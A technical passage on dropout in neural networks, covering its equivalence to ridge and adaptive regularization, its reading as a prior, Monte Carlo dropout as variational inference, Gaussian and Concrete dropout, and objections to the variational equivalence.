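Because of the factor Sᵢ, changing an input's units does not change the predictions. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes dropout in linear regression as ridge regression after normalising each input, which is standard practice. Helmbold and Long proved that dropout in deep networks also has several scaling invariances that weight decay lacks.

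To read the penalty as a prior, let the observation noise have variance s² and give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τᵢ². Maximising the posterior then means minimising the squared error plus Σᵢ (s²/τᵢ²)βᵢ². This is the dropout objective if

τᵢ² = (p/(1 − p)) × s²/Sᵢ.

Because the weights are Gaussian, the prior over functions is a GP with the linear kernel k(x, x′) = Σᵢ τᵢ²xᵢxᵢ′. The weights that minimise the dropout objective give exactly the posterior mean of this GP, but not its variance, which also depends on s².

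### A prior that changes with the data

In an example with 100 observations and two input features, the common feature equals 1 in 90 observations, the rare feature equals 1 in the other 10, and each is otherwise 0. The average output is 1 in both groups, so least squares gives both features a weight of 1. The table compares dropout at p = 0.5 with ordinary ridge regression at λ = 50, taking s² = 1, for these 100 observations and for 100 times as many.

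| Feature | Observations where it is 1 | Standard deviation of dropout prior | Weight with dropout | Weight with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Rare | 10 | 0.316 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Common, more data | 9,000 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Rare, more data | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Ridge regression shrinks a rare feature's weight much more than a common one's, while dropout shrinks both by the same factor, p. Dropout penalizes the rare feature's weight less because its prior for that weight is wider.

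The table also shows that this is not a prior in the usual sense, because its width depends on the inputs and it tightens as fast as the evidence grows. More data bring the ridge regression weights close to 1 but leave the dropout weights at 0.5. If the common feature's true weight is 1, the larger data set gives a posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.007, so the true weight is 67 standard deviations from the mean. Clara and colleagues use a different example, with orthogonal inputs, to show that the estimate need not approach the true weights however much data there is.

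A regression prior can depend on the inputs, since the model does not try to predict them. For orthogonal inputs, the dropout prior is Zellner's g-prior, a standard choice in Bayesian regression, with g = p/(1 − p), where p is the keep probability. But statisticians often set g equal to the number of observations, which stops the prior from tightening as observations are added. With 100 observations, that would mean a keep probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5.

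Dividing the trained weights by p would correct the estimates in the table, but the right correction depends on how the inputs are related. If d inputs are identical copies of one another, dropout multiplies the least-squares prediction by

1/(1 + (1 − p)/(pd)).

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 for one input, 0.91 for ten copies and 0.99 for a hundred. Redundant inputs average out the noise, so dropout shrinks the prediction less. Dividing by p would then nearly double the prediction. The term (1 − p)/(pd) is the squared relative spread of identical hidden units from the previous section.

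### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With zₙ = Σᵢ βᵢxₙᵢ, the predicted probability that yₙ = 1 is πₙ = 1/(1 + exp(−zₙ)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(zₙ)) − yₙzₙ. Dropout replaces zₙ by a noisy z̃ₙ with the same mean. This leaves the average of yₙz̃ₙ unchanged, so the only addition to the loss is

Σₙ {E[log(1 + exp(z̃ₙ))] − log(1 + exp(zₙ))}.

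As Wager and colleagues point out, this penalty does not depend on the labels yₙ. They approximate it by half the curvature of log(1 + exp(z)), which is πₙ(1 − πₙ), times the variance of z̃ₙ:

((1 − p)/(2p)) × Σₙ πₙ(1 − πₙ) Σᵢ βᵢ²xₙᵢ².

The strength of the penalty now depends on the predictions as well as the inputs, so Wager and colleagues call it adaptive. The factor πₙ(1 − πₙ) is 0.25 when πₙ is 0.5 and close to zero when the prediction is confident (πₙ near 0 or 1). A large weight therefore adds little penalty if its feature is usually zero and the model makes confident predictions whenever the feature is nonzero.

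They tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of cases, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active informative feature, compared with 66% for an ordinary squared penalty. Over all test cases, accuracy was 55% with dropout and 53% with the squared penalty. The simulation was designed to match the conditions in which the theory favours dropout, so it tests the mechanism but does not show how often real data meet those conditions.

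Since the penalty does not depend on labels, one can also estimate it from unlabelled examples. Wager and colleagues did this for film reviews and improved on the best published accuracy of the time. But using unlabelled examples makes the penalty less like an ordinary prior, since in standard Bayesian regression, inputs without outputs provide no information about the weights.

### Where the approximation fails

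On a document-classification task, Wager and colleagues found the approximation accurate for most of training, but less so as the predictions became very confident. A single observation with one input equal to 1 shows how large the error can become. At p = 0.5 the exact and approximate penalties are:

| Weight | Exact penalty | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
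| 5 | 0.340 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 |

The approximation falls back towards zero because the curvature vanishes as predictions become confident. But dropping the input moves the prediction back to 50%, far outside the region where the approximation holds.

Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, analysed the exact penalty. If only one weight is non-zero, the average penalty per observation never exceeds (1 − p) × ln 2 times the proportion of observations in which that weight's feature is non-zero. The penalty therefore stays bounded however large the weight grows, and the bound is lower for rare features. Under a Gaussian prior with fixed variance, the penalty would grow with the square of the weight.

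With several weights, the penalty depends on whether their contributions to the prediction have the same sign. For one observation with two inputs equal to 1 and p = 0.5, the weights (5, 0) have a penalty of 0.34. Raising the second weight to 5 lowers the penalty to 0.17, because the prediction now stays confident when either input is dropped alone. Changing the second weight to −5 raises the penalty to 2.15, because the contributions cancel and dropping either one produces a confident prediction. A Gaussian prior with equal variances would penalise (5, 5) and (5, −5) equally, and each twice as much as (5, 0).

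The exact penalty does not correspond to a proper prior. Helmbold and Long proved that the penalty stays bounded as one weight goes to infinity, provided that the contributions of the other features stay bounded. The implied density, exp(−penalty), therefore stays above some positive value over a region of infinite volume, so no rescaling can make it integrate to 1.

Helmbold and Long also constructed data sets on which dropout and a squared penalty give very different results. In one, the first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The others are each right only slightly more than half the time, but a majority vote among them is always correct. With more than 125 features and p = 0.5, the best classifier under dropout is wrong at least 10% of the time, because the weak features often disagree and dropout penalises large weights on them. A sufficiently weak squared penalty gives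 a perfect classifier. In another data set, perfect classification requires a very large weight on one nearly perfect feature. Dropout makes no errors on this data set for any p of at least 0.5, while a squared penalty with λ between 0.01 and 1 makes errors at least one time in seven.

### A shared random scale for each unit

The penalties above come from averaging the loss over masks. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2018) instead moves the noise into the prior on the weights, an approach that works for networks of any depth.

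Suppose that a hidden unit has output h, and that its outgoing weights w₁, w₂, … have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance σ². Multiplying h by noise ξ changes its contribution to unit j of the next layer from hwⱼ to hξwⱼ. Keeping h and replacing the weight wⱼ with vⱼ = ξwⱼ gives the same contribution. Given ξ, vⱼ is Gaussian with variance ξ²σ². Averaged over ξ, its distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, known as a scale mixture. Moving the noise from the output to the weights is exact because the noise acts before the next layer applies its nonlinear function.

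The same ξ multiplies all the outgoing weights of a unit, so they become large or small together. This is the network version of automatic relevance determination, in which all the weights leaving a unit share an unknown variance. If that variance is very small, the unit has almost no effect.

With dropout, ξ is 0 or 1, so a unit's outgoing weights are either all zero or all Gaussian. Each weight then has a spike-and-slab prior, like the length-scales in the earlier section on dropping inputs. Rayleigh noise instead gives a Laplace prior, and half-Cauchy noise gives the "horseshoe", a common prior for sparse problems. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) notes that Kuo and Mallick had used Bernoulli multipliers in linear regression over a decade before dropout, to find the posterior probability that each input matters.

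Training with dropout does not compute this posterior. For given weights w, the spike-and-slab model uses log E[p(data | w, ξ)], the logarithm of the average likelihood over masks ξ. Dropout uses E[log p(data | w, ξ)], the average log-likelihood, which is never larger. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore describe dropout with weight decay as maximising a lower bound on the posterior density of the weights.

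This bound can be very loose. Suppose that one input equals 1 in 100 observations, that every output is 1, and that s² = 1. Set w = 1 and use a mask with p = 0.5, without dividing by p. The model fits perfectly if the input is on, and its log likelihood is lower by 50 if the input is off. Leaving out a common constant, the values are:

- −0.7 for the spike-and-slab model, in which all the observations share one mask;
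- −21.9 for a model with a fresh mask for each observation;
- −25 for the dropout objective.

The dropout objective is much closer to the model with fresh masks. In the spike-and-slab model, as in the earlier example of a shared mask on a single input, the data make it practically certain that the input is on, which removes almost all the shrinkage.

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that a fixed p is natural in a prior, so their model avoids the objection that dropout's uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. This is true of the exact posterior under their prior, but not of ordinary dropout, which keeps drawing masks with the original p.

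The equivalence follows from algebra, so the experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues test better ways of fitting the model. One method tightens the bound by giving more weight to masks under which the data are more likely. A variant sets these weights by rank, and its error was lower than the dropout results reported by Gal and Ghahramani on all seven regression data sets. On concrete strength, its error was 3.94, compared with 4.81 for dropout. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tighter bound. Nalisnick and colleagues took the dropout figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. On the energy data, the keep probability was 0.995, so nearly all masks fitted the data about equally well and the likelihood-based weights were almost equal.

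They also fitted networks with skip connections by variational inference, using one random scale per unit and another per layer. This model had an average rank of 2.0 among six methods, compared with 4.4 for dropout, but the ranks varied widely between data sets. On the energy data, dropout had a much lower error than this model (0.47 against 0.85).

### The noise in actual training

The ridge result describes the minimum of an averaged objective, but dropout training draws a new mask at every step. For linear regression with a constant learning rate, Clara and colleagues found that the expected weights converge exponentially fast to the ridge solution. The weights themselves never stop fluctuating around it unless the inputs are orthogonal.

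An example with two inputs shows why. Both inputs and the output equal 1, and p = 0.5, again without dividing by p. The averaged objective is smallest when both weights are 2/3. When both inputs are on, the prediction is 4/3, so the next step lowers the weights. When only one is on, the prediction is 2/3, so the next step raises that input's weight. These changes cancel on average but not at any single step. With orthogonal inputs, the best value of one weight does not depend on whether the other input is on, and the fluctuations die out.

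In *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024) proved that for small learning rates, the gap between the weights and the ridge solution is approximately Gaussian, and its typical size is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Averaging the weights over training removes the gap in the long run. They also extended the analysis to training on one new observation at a time.

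The effect of dropout also depends on where the mask is applied. Clara and colleagues considered a simplified method that computes the gradient with all inputs on and then masks the gradient. If the least-squares solution is unique and the learning rate is small enough, this method converges to it, with no penalty and no lasting noise. But in the experiment by Chizat and colleagues described above, masking only the gradient updates of a wide network gave almost the full benefit of dropout. A ridge-like penalty cannot explain that benefit, because masking the gradient in this way adds no penalty to the average update.

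In deep networks, a ridge penalty describes dropout poorly. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on MNIST with dropout, then measured the gradient of the loss with dropout turned off. If dropout acted like a ridge penalty, the gradient of that penalty would cancel the gradient of the loss. The best-fitting ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the loss gradient, and networks retrained with this penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance. But they used a single penalty strength λ for all weights, so the result is stronger evidence against plain weight decay than against an adaptive penalty.

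*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) separates the effect of dropout's averaged penalty from the effect of its noise in a language model. Averaging the loss over k masks at each step reduces the noise without changing the averaged objective. An explicit penalty without dropout did better than training with 32 masks per step, but worse than ordinary dropout with one. With 2, 4 or 8 masks, adding artificial noise to the updates restored the performance of ordinary dropout. Both the penalty and the noise therefore contributed to the benefit. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) extends the explicit penalty to transformers by adding a term that depends on the attention layers. Its penalty is deterministic, so it reproduces the averaged objective without the noise of random masks.

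## Dropout training as variational inference

The models in the previous section put dropout's noise into the penalty or the prior on the weights. Gal and Ghahramani instead use a plain Gaussian prior, and dropout appears only in q, the approximation to the posterior. On this reading, training with dropout and weight decay is variational inference, and the spread of predictions across dropout masks estimates epistemic uncertainty. Some steps of the derivation are exact and others are approximations.

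### From a kernel to a network with Gaussian weights

In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani start with a GP whose kernel is an average over random features,

k(x, x′) = E[h(x)h(x′)], with h(x) = φ(w·x + b),

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, w is a vector of standard Gaussian weights and b is a random bias. This is Neal's kernel for an infinitely wide network whose output weights have variance 1. They then draw K sets of weights and biases and replace the expectation by an average over the K resulting features:

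k̂(x, x′) = (1/K) × [h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + h_K(x)h_K(x′)].

This step is an approximation, with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√K.

The next step is exact. Given the features, a GP with kernel k̂ is the same as the weighted sum

f(x) = (1/√K) × [v₁h₁(x) + … + v_K h_K(x)],

where the vᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. The model is now a network with one hidden layer of K units and Gaussian priors on two weight matrices, W₁ into the hidden layer and W₂ out of it. The observations have Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, where τ is called the precision (1/s² in the earlier notation).

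From this point on, the sampled features are unknown weights to be inferred from the data. The original GP has a fixed kernel, but the network's posterior over W₁ can favour some features over others. Inference therefore targets the posterior of a finite Bayesian neural network, which approaches the GP posterior only as K grows.

The argument can also start from the network, without a GP, as in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). This extends it to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image and need not correspond to any GP.

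### Dropout as the approximate posterior

Gal and Ghahramani approximate the posterior over W₁ and W₂ with a family in which the weights leaving each unit form a row, and each row independently has the distribution

q(row) = p × N(m, δ²I) + (1 − p) × N(0, δ²I).

Here N(m, δ²I) is a Gaussian with mean m and a very small standard deviation δ in every direction. With probability p the row is close to the learned vector m, and otherwise it is close to zero. If δ is as small as a computer's rounding error, a draw from q is the matrix M of learned vectors with some rows set to zero, which is what dropout does to a network with weights M. Each bias has a single narrow Gaussian, so no mask affects it.

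Training adjusts only the vectors m, so the family is restrictive. A weight with learned value m has mean pm and variance p(1 − p)m², so its standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times the size of its mean. This ratio is 100% at p = 0.5 and 33% at p = 0.9. More data cannot reduce this relative uncertainty while p stays fixed, although the uncertainty of the network's output can still change.

### One mask for each data point

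The first part of the lower bound L(q) is the average log likelihood under q. The observations are independent given the weights, so the log likelihood is a sum of one term per data point, and its average is the sum of the terms' averages. We can estimate each term's average with a separate draw of the weights. Drawing once for each data point is the same as training with a fresh dropout mask for each example.

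Dropout training can therefore use fresh masks to estimate a sum of averages, even though the Bayesian model has one set of weights for all inputs. Using fresh masks does not imply that the function changes from one input to the next, whereas it does change in the earlier model of a GP with extra noise.

One shared mask for a whole batch of examples would give the same estimate on average, but a noisier one. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, explain why. If Lᵢ is the log likelihood of example i, the average over a batch of M examples has variance

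(1/M) × Var(Lᵢ) + ((M − 1)/M) × Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ).

Drawing the weight noise separately for each example makes the covariance between examples zero, so larger batches reduce the variance of the gradient. If the whole batch shares one draw, the covariance remains, however large the batch. In an experiment on MNIST with Gaussian weight noise and batches of 1,000, the top layer's gradients after ten epochs had a variance of 49,000 with one draw per batch and 14,000 with one draw per example.

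### The KL term as weight decay

The other part of the bound is the KL divergence between q and the prior. Suppose a row has K weights, each with prior variance 1/l². Gal and Ghahramani call l the prior length-scale, because a small l allows large weights and therefore rapidly varying functions.

The KL divergence is the average of −log(prior) under q, minus the entropy of q. The first part is exactly

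(l²/2) × (p‖m‖² + Kδ²) + constant,

where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared entries of m. For the entropy, Gal and Ghahramani assume that the two narrow Gaussians barely overlap, which they justify for rows with many weights. The entropy of q is then that of one narrow Gaussian plus that of the mask, and neither depends on m. This gives

KL ≈ (p l²/2) × ‖m‖² + constant.

For any fixed δ, ignoring the overlap causes an error of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per row, the maximum entropy of a two-state mask. The size of δ is a bigger problem, because the constant contains −K log δ and becomes infinite as δ goes to zero. Gal and Ghahramani suggest a δ of about 10⁻³³, which keeps the constant finite, but critics dispute whether the divergence is still meaningful at that value.

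Changing the sign of the bound, dividing by τN and dropping the constants gives the quantity to minimise:

(1/2N) Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + (p l²/2Nτ) × ‖M₁‖² + (p/2Nτ) × ‖M₂‖² + a penalty on the biases.

The prediction ŷₙ uses a new dropout mask for each n, so the first term is the usual squared-error loss of dropout training. The other terms are weight decay. For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error and τ is set to 1.

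Because of the factor p, weight decay should be weaker when dropout removes more units. The two layers also need different amounts of weight decay. Most software omits the factor 1/√K in front of the output layer, which gives the output weights a prior variance of 1/K and makes their penalty Kp/(2Nτ). Using the same weight decay λ for both layers, as people usually do, is consistent with this prior only if l² = K. For 1,000 hidden units, l would have to be about 32. The main paper avoids the conflict by giving all layers the same length-scale.

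### Deeper networks

To add a second hidden layer, Gal and Ghahramani use a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one GP is the input to the next. The first GP now has K₂ outputs f₁, …, f_K₂, one for each unit of the second hidden layer, and each is a weighted sum of the first layer's features. The second GP has the kernel

k₂(f, f′) = (1/K₂) × E[φ(f₁ + b₁)φ(f₁′ + b₁) + … + φ(f_K₂ + b_K₂)φ(f_K₂′ + b_K₂)],

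where only the biases are random. The kernel needs no weights of its own because the fᵢ already contain them.

They estimate this expectation with a single draw of the bias vector. The draw contains K₂ biases, so if these are independent, the estimate averages over K₂ random terms and is accurate for a wide layer. Rewriting the second GP as a weighted sum then introduces Gaussian output weights as before, which gives an ordinary network with two hidden layers.

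If the first layer's kernel had been reused, its random weights would have multiplied the weights already inside the fᵢ. The product of two Gaussian matrices has a complicated distribution, so the prior would no longer have been a plain Gaussian on each weight matrix.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani call prediction with draws from the fitted q Monte Carlo dropout. For a new input x₀, the procedure is:

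1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay in the usual way.
2. Leave dropout on and run x₀ through the network T times, with a new mask each time, to get ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T.
3. Use the average of these outputs as the prediction.
4. Use their variance plus 1/τ as the predictive variance.

In step 4, the variance over masks represents epistemic uncertainty and 1/τ represents observation noise. Suppose five masks give outputs of 2.1, 1.7, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.9. The prediction is their mean, 2.0, and the variance over masks is 0.056. If τ = 4.5, the noise adds 0.222, so the total variance is 0.278 and the standard deviation is 0.53.

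Srivastava and colleagues had already averaged predictions over masks, so only the use of the variance was new. Computing it requires no change to the trained network, and the T passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

In convolutional networks, the usual shortcut of scaling the weights by p works poorly if dropout follows every convolution. Gal and Ghahramani found that averaging predictions over dropout masks worked considerably better, and suggested that the shortcut's failure is why people rarely used dropout after convolutions.

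### The precision formula

If λ is the weight decay, comparing it with the penalty above gives

τ = p l²/(2Nλ).

For p = 0.9, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 4.5 if l = 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.47. If l = 0.1, τ is 0.045 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.7. In the example with five masks, the predictive standard deviation would then be 4.7 instead of 0.53, with almost all of it due to the noise term. Noise this large would make no sense if the outputs have been scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

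The formula therefore does not estimate the noise from the data. The observations enter only through their number. With λ fixed, ten times as many observations would lower τ from 4.5 to 0.45, as if collecting more data made each observation noisier. It makes more sense to choose l and τ first and then set λ = p l²/(2Nτ). Gal and Ghahramani do this in their regression experiments, choosing τ by its performance on held-out data.

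Applying the formula also requires care with conventions:

- **Loss:** The formula assumes half the mean squared error. If the software minimises the full mean squared error, τ is twice as large.
- **Rescaling:** The formula assumes that dropout does not divide the surviving outputs by p. If it does, the stored weights are p times the learned vectors m, and the formula becomes τ = l²/(2pNλ). In the example with l = 1, this raises τ from 4.5 to 5.6. At p = 0.5 it makes τ four times as large. The code that Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, provide includes this correction.
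- **Meaning of p:** Entering a library's dropout rate of 0.1 instead of the keep probability of 0.9 would give a τ of 0.5 instead of 4.5.

### Predictions at several inputs

A draw from q is a single function, so joint predictions at several inputs need a shared mask for each draw. Using a fresh mask for each input doesn't change the mean and variance at any single input, but it changes how the predictions vary together. In the earlier example of a single trained unit with p = 0.5, the output is 0 or 6 at each of two inputs, with variance 9. With a shared mask, the sum of the two outputs is 0 or 12, with variance 36, and their difference is always zero. With fresh masks, the sum and the difference both have variance 18. If the outputs were demand on two days, fresh masks would understate the uncertainty about total demand and overstate the uncertainty about which day has more.

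In his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal noted that the curves in his earlier plots were extremely jagged because he had used a new mask at each test point. The curves were smooth when he used one set of masks for all test points. He still recommends a new mask at each test point when only the mean and variance are needed, because this gives estimates with lower variance.

Plots of whole functions drawn from q also show that when a network has a single input and dropout removes it with probability 0.1, one function in ten is completely flat. Gal notes that this may be undesirable in a posterior. He avoids it by setting the first layer's keep probability to 1, which gives up any uncertainty about that layer's weights.

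### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression data sets, using small networks, most with 50 hidden units, and keep probabilities of 0.95 or 0.995. They compared it with an earlier variational method by Graves and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which also fits a distribution over the weights. The table gives the error (root mean squared) and log likelihood for five of the data sets. Higher log likelihood is better, and it also depends on the predicted uncertainty.

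| Data set | Error: Graves | Error: PBP | Error: dropout | Log likelihood: Graves | Log likelihood: PBP | Log likelihood: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Protein structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
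| Yacht | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Dropout had the highest log likelihood on all ten data sets, and had or tied for the lowest error on all except the yacht data. These strong results, and the fact that people could apply the method to networks they already had, help explain why it became popular.

They are less informative about the quality of the variational approximation. On the Boston data, the same network without dropout had an error of 3.07 and a log likelihood of −2.59. This was close to PBP and well ahead of Graves's method, so most of the advantage over Graves came from something other than the dropout masks. The masks added 0.13 to the log likelihood, so the model gave the test outcomes about 14% more probability density (as a geometric mean).

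Training time also affected the results. Gal and Ghahramani had limited it to match the running time of PBP. When they later trained ten times longer, the error on the energy data fell from 1.66 to 1.09, and adding a second hidden layer reduced it to 0.47. Both reductions were larger than the original gap of 0.14 between dropout and PBP.

Other experiments examined the uncertainty on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Networks with four or five layers of 1,024 units failed to continue the seasonal cycle beyond the data. The spread of predictions across dropout masks grew with distance from the data in ReLU networks but stayed bounded in tanh networks. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the two nonlinear functions correspond to different GP kernels. Whether the spread indicates that an input is unfamiliar therefore depends partly on the choice of nonlinear function. In the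 tanh networks, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to almost the same spread by the end of training.

Monte Carlo dropout filled gaps in a solar irradiance record well but was overconfident, while a Gaussian process gave intervals that were too wide. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the overconfidence to variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty when the true posterior lies outside the chosen family of distributions. They also warn that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated, since its scale can vary with the size of the data values.

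Gal and Ghahramani also used dropout masks to guide exploration in a simulated world, where an agent learned which objects to approach and which to avoid. At each step, the agent drew one mask and took the action with the highest predicted value, a strategy called Thompson sampling. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches, while an agent that explored by sometimes acting at random took 175 batches. But the Thompson sampling agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to its continued random sampling. The other agent had largely stopped exploring by then.

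### Gaussian dropout

Kingma and colleagues give a different variational account for the Gaussian dropout that Srivastava and colleagues tested. The Gaussian noise has mean 1 and variance α = (1 − p)/p, so α is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.25 at p = 0.8.

If a unit with output a has an outgoing weight θ, the noise turns its contribution aθ into a Gaussian with mean aθ and variance αa²θ². Drawing the weight from N(θ, αθ²) has the same effect, and Kingma and colleagues use this distribution as the approximate posterior. In one version, all the weights leaving a unit share the same noise, as in ordinary dropout, and in another each weight has its own.

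With independent noise, the input to each unit in the next layer is a sum of Gaussian contributions, so it is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aᵢθᵢ and variance α Σ aᵢ²θᵢ². The "local reparameterization trick" of the title is to draw this sum directly instead of drawing the weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. One epoch of training took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when drawing separate weights for each example. After ten epochs, the variance of the top layer's gradients was 7,800 instead of 14,000.

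The prior also differs from Gal and Ghahramani's. Standard Gaussian dropout maximises only the average log likelihood, with no weight decay, so it is a variational method only if the KL term does not depend on θ. Kingma and colleagues show that only the log-uniform prior meets this condition. Under this prior, the logarithm of a weight's size is equally likely to take any value. The prior later drew objections because it does not integrate to 1.

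The KL term still depends on α, so one can learn the amount of noise by maximising the bound. More noise lowers the KL term but usually makes the fit worse. By their approximation, raising α from 0.25 to 1 lowers the KL term by 0.73 per weight. They call the method variational dropout and allow a separate α for each layer, unit or weight. They cap α at 1 because training tended to get stuck at very large values.

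On MNIST, learned noise did as well as or better than fixed noise at every network size. It helped small networks most, where the learned noise was much weaker than in large networks. The best results came from dividing the KL term by 3, which seemed to prevent underfitting. With this change, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(data), so the best-performing version is not strictly variational inference for the stated model.

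### Learning the keep probability

*Concrete Dropout* learns the keep probability p of ordinary dropout. Gal and colleagues argue that fixing p prevents epistemic uncertainty from shrinking as it should with more data, because only changes to the weights can then reduce it. With unlimited data, p should approach 1.

When p varies, the entropy of the mask is no longer a constant. For a layer that receives K masked inputs, the KL term is

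(p l²/2) × ‖M‖² − K × H(p) + constant, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy H(p) is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 1, so this term pulls p towards 0.5. For K = 1,000, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 increases K × H(p) by 368. With ten observations, this increase equals 37 units of log likelihood per observation, which can easily outweigh a worse fit. With 10,000 observations, it equals only 0.037 units per observation. The optimal p therefore tends to rise as data accumulate.

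Gradient descent cannot adjust p directly, because a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, called a Concrete distribution. They draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

r̃ = sigmoid([log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))]/t), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The "temperature" t is 0.1 in their code. The value of r̃ exceeds one half with probability exactly p and is usually close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.8, for example, u = 0.3 gives r̃ = 0.995 and u = 0.1 gives r̃ = 0.0003. For a given u, r̃ changes smoothly with p, so the network can learn p along with its weights.

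In a test with data from a noisy straight line, the learned keep probabilities were near 0.5 in all layers with 10 observations and between 0.6 and 0.8 with 10,000. The spread of predictions across masks fell accordingly, and the estimated noise approached its true standard deviation of 1. In another experiment, an agent learned to balance a pendulum, and the keep probability also rose as the agent gathered data. The agent earned about the same reward as with a well-chosen fixed keep probability.

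On nine regression data sets, learning p did not clearly improve on choosing it by hand. The log likelihood was higher on four and lower on five. The log likelihood also depends strongly on τ. On the energy data, optimising τ alone for longer raised it from −2.30 to −0.84, while the error stayed at 0.46. This gain was more than twice the difference of 0.64 between the final model and hand-tuned dropout.

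The clearest benefit of learning the keep probabilities was convenience, since trying many values of p takes a lot of computation for large networks. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.4% with learned keep probabilities and 67.2% with a hand-tuned value of 0.8, both averaged over masks. The learned version was also better calibrated.

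The learned values of p differed between layers. On all the regression data sets, p rose almost to 1 for the inputs, so the network dropped almost none of them. On MNIST, p also approached 1 in the first two layers, but only after the network had seen many examples. Gal and colleagues therefore advise against switching off dropout in the early layers in advance, because uncertainty about those layers may still matter when there is little data.

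## Where the variational equivalence breaks down

Gal and Ghahramani call dropout "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep GP. Critics have raised several objections, some of which have good answers. They ask which model dropout approximates, whether the KL divergence in the derivation exists, whether Gaussian dropout has a usable prior, and whether a set of dropout masks can resemble a posterior.

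### Which model dropout approximates

The derivation approximates the posterior of a finite Bayesian network with K sampled features, not that of the original GP. If the features are fixed, the function depends on only K output weights, so K noise-free observations usually determine it everywhere, and the posterior variance is zero even far from the data. No finite number of observations can fully determine a function under a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. In the actual network, the features are also uncertain, which restores some of the variance.

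Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge this, describing the model as a deep GP "marginalised over its finite rank covariance function parameters". The objection therefore applies mainly to looser versions of the claim. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), for example, states that any infinitely wide network with Monte Carlo dropout is equivalent to variational inference in a deep GP.

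Matthews and colleagues proved that the network's prior becomes an ordinary GP when every layer becomes wide. The deep GP in the derivation also becomes an ordinary GP, because the kernel of its second GP is an average over the K₂ outputs of the first, and this average stops being random as K₂ grows.

Dropout can also approximate the posterior poorly even when the model has a GP limit. Suppose that a network has K fixed hidden features with values ±1 and standard Gaussian output weights, and that we observe the value 1 at one input with noise variance 0.1. With dropout at p = 0.5 on the hidden units and K = 1,000, minimising the objective from the previous section gives a prediction of 0.83 at that input, reasonably close to the exact posterior mean of 0.91. But the variance over masks is only 0.0007 at every input, and it shrinks like 1/K. The exact posterior variance is 0.09 at the observed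 input and 1 wherever the function is uncorrelated with the observation.

### The KL divergence does not exist

KL(q ‖ prior) is defined only if q is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, meaning that every set with probability zero under the prior also has probability zero under q. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, illustrate how this can fail with a line in a plane. If the prior is an ordinary two-dimensional Gaussian, it gives the line probability zero because a line has no area, while a q confined to the line gives it probability 1. The ratio q(w)/prior(w) in the KL divergence then compares a density per unit of length with a density per unit of area, so its value changes with the units of measurement. The divergence is therefore undefined, although many authors set it to infinity.

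Ordinary dropout has this problem because q puts all its probability for each row of weights on two points, zero and the learned vector m. Gaussian dropout has the same problem when all the weights leaving a unit share the same noise, because each row is then a random multiple of one vector and q lies on a line, as in the illustration. Gaussian dropout with separate noise for each weight avoids the problem. Setting the divergence to infinity would not help, because every m would then be equally bad.

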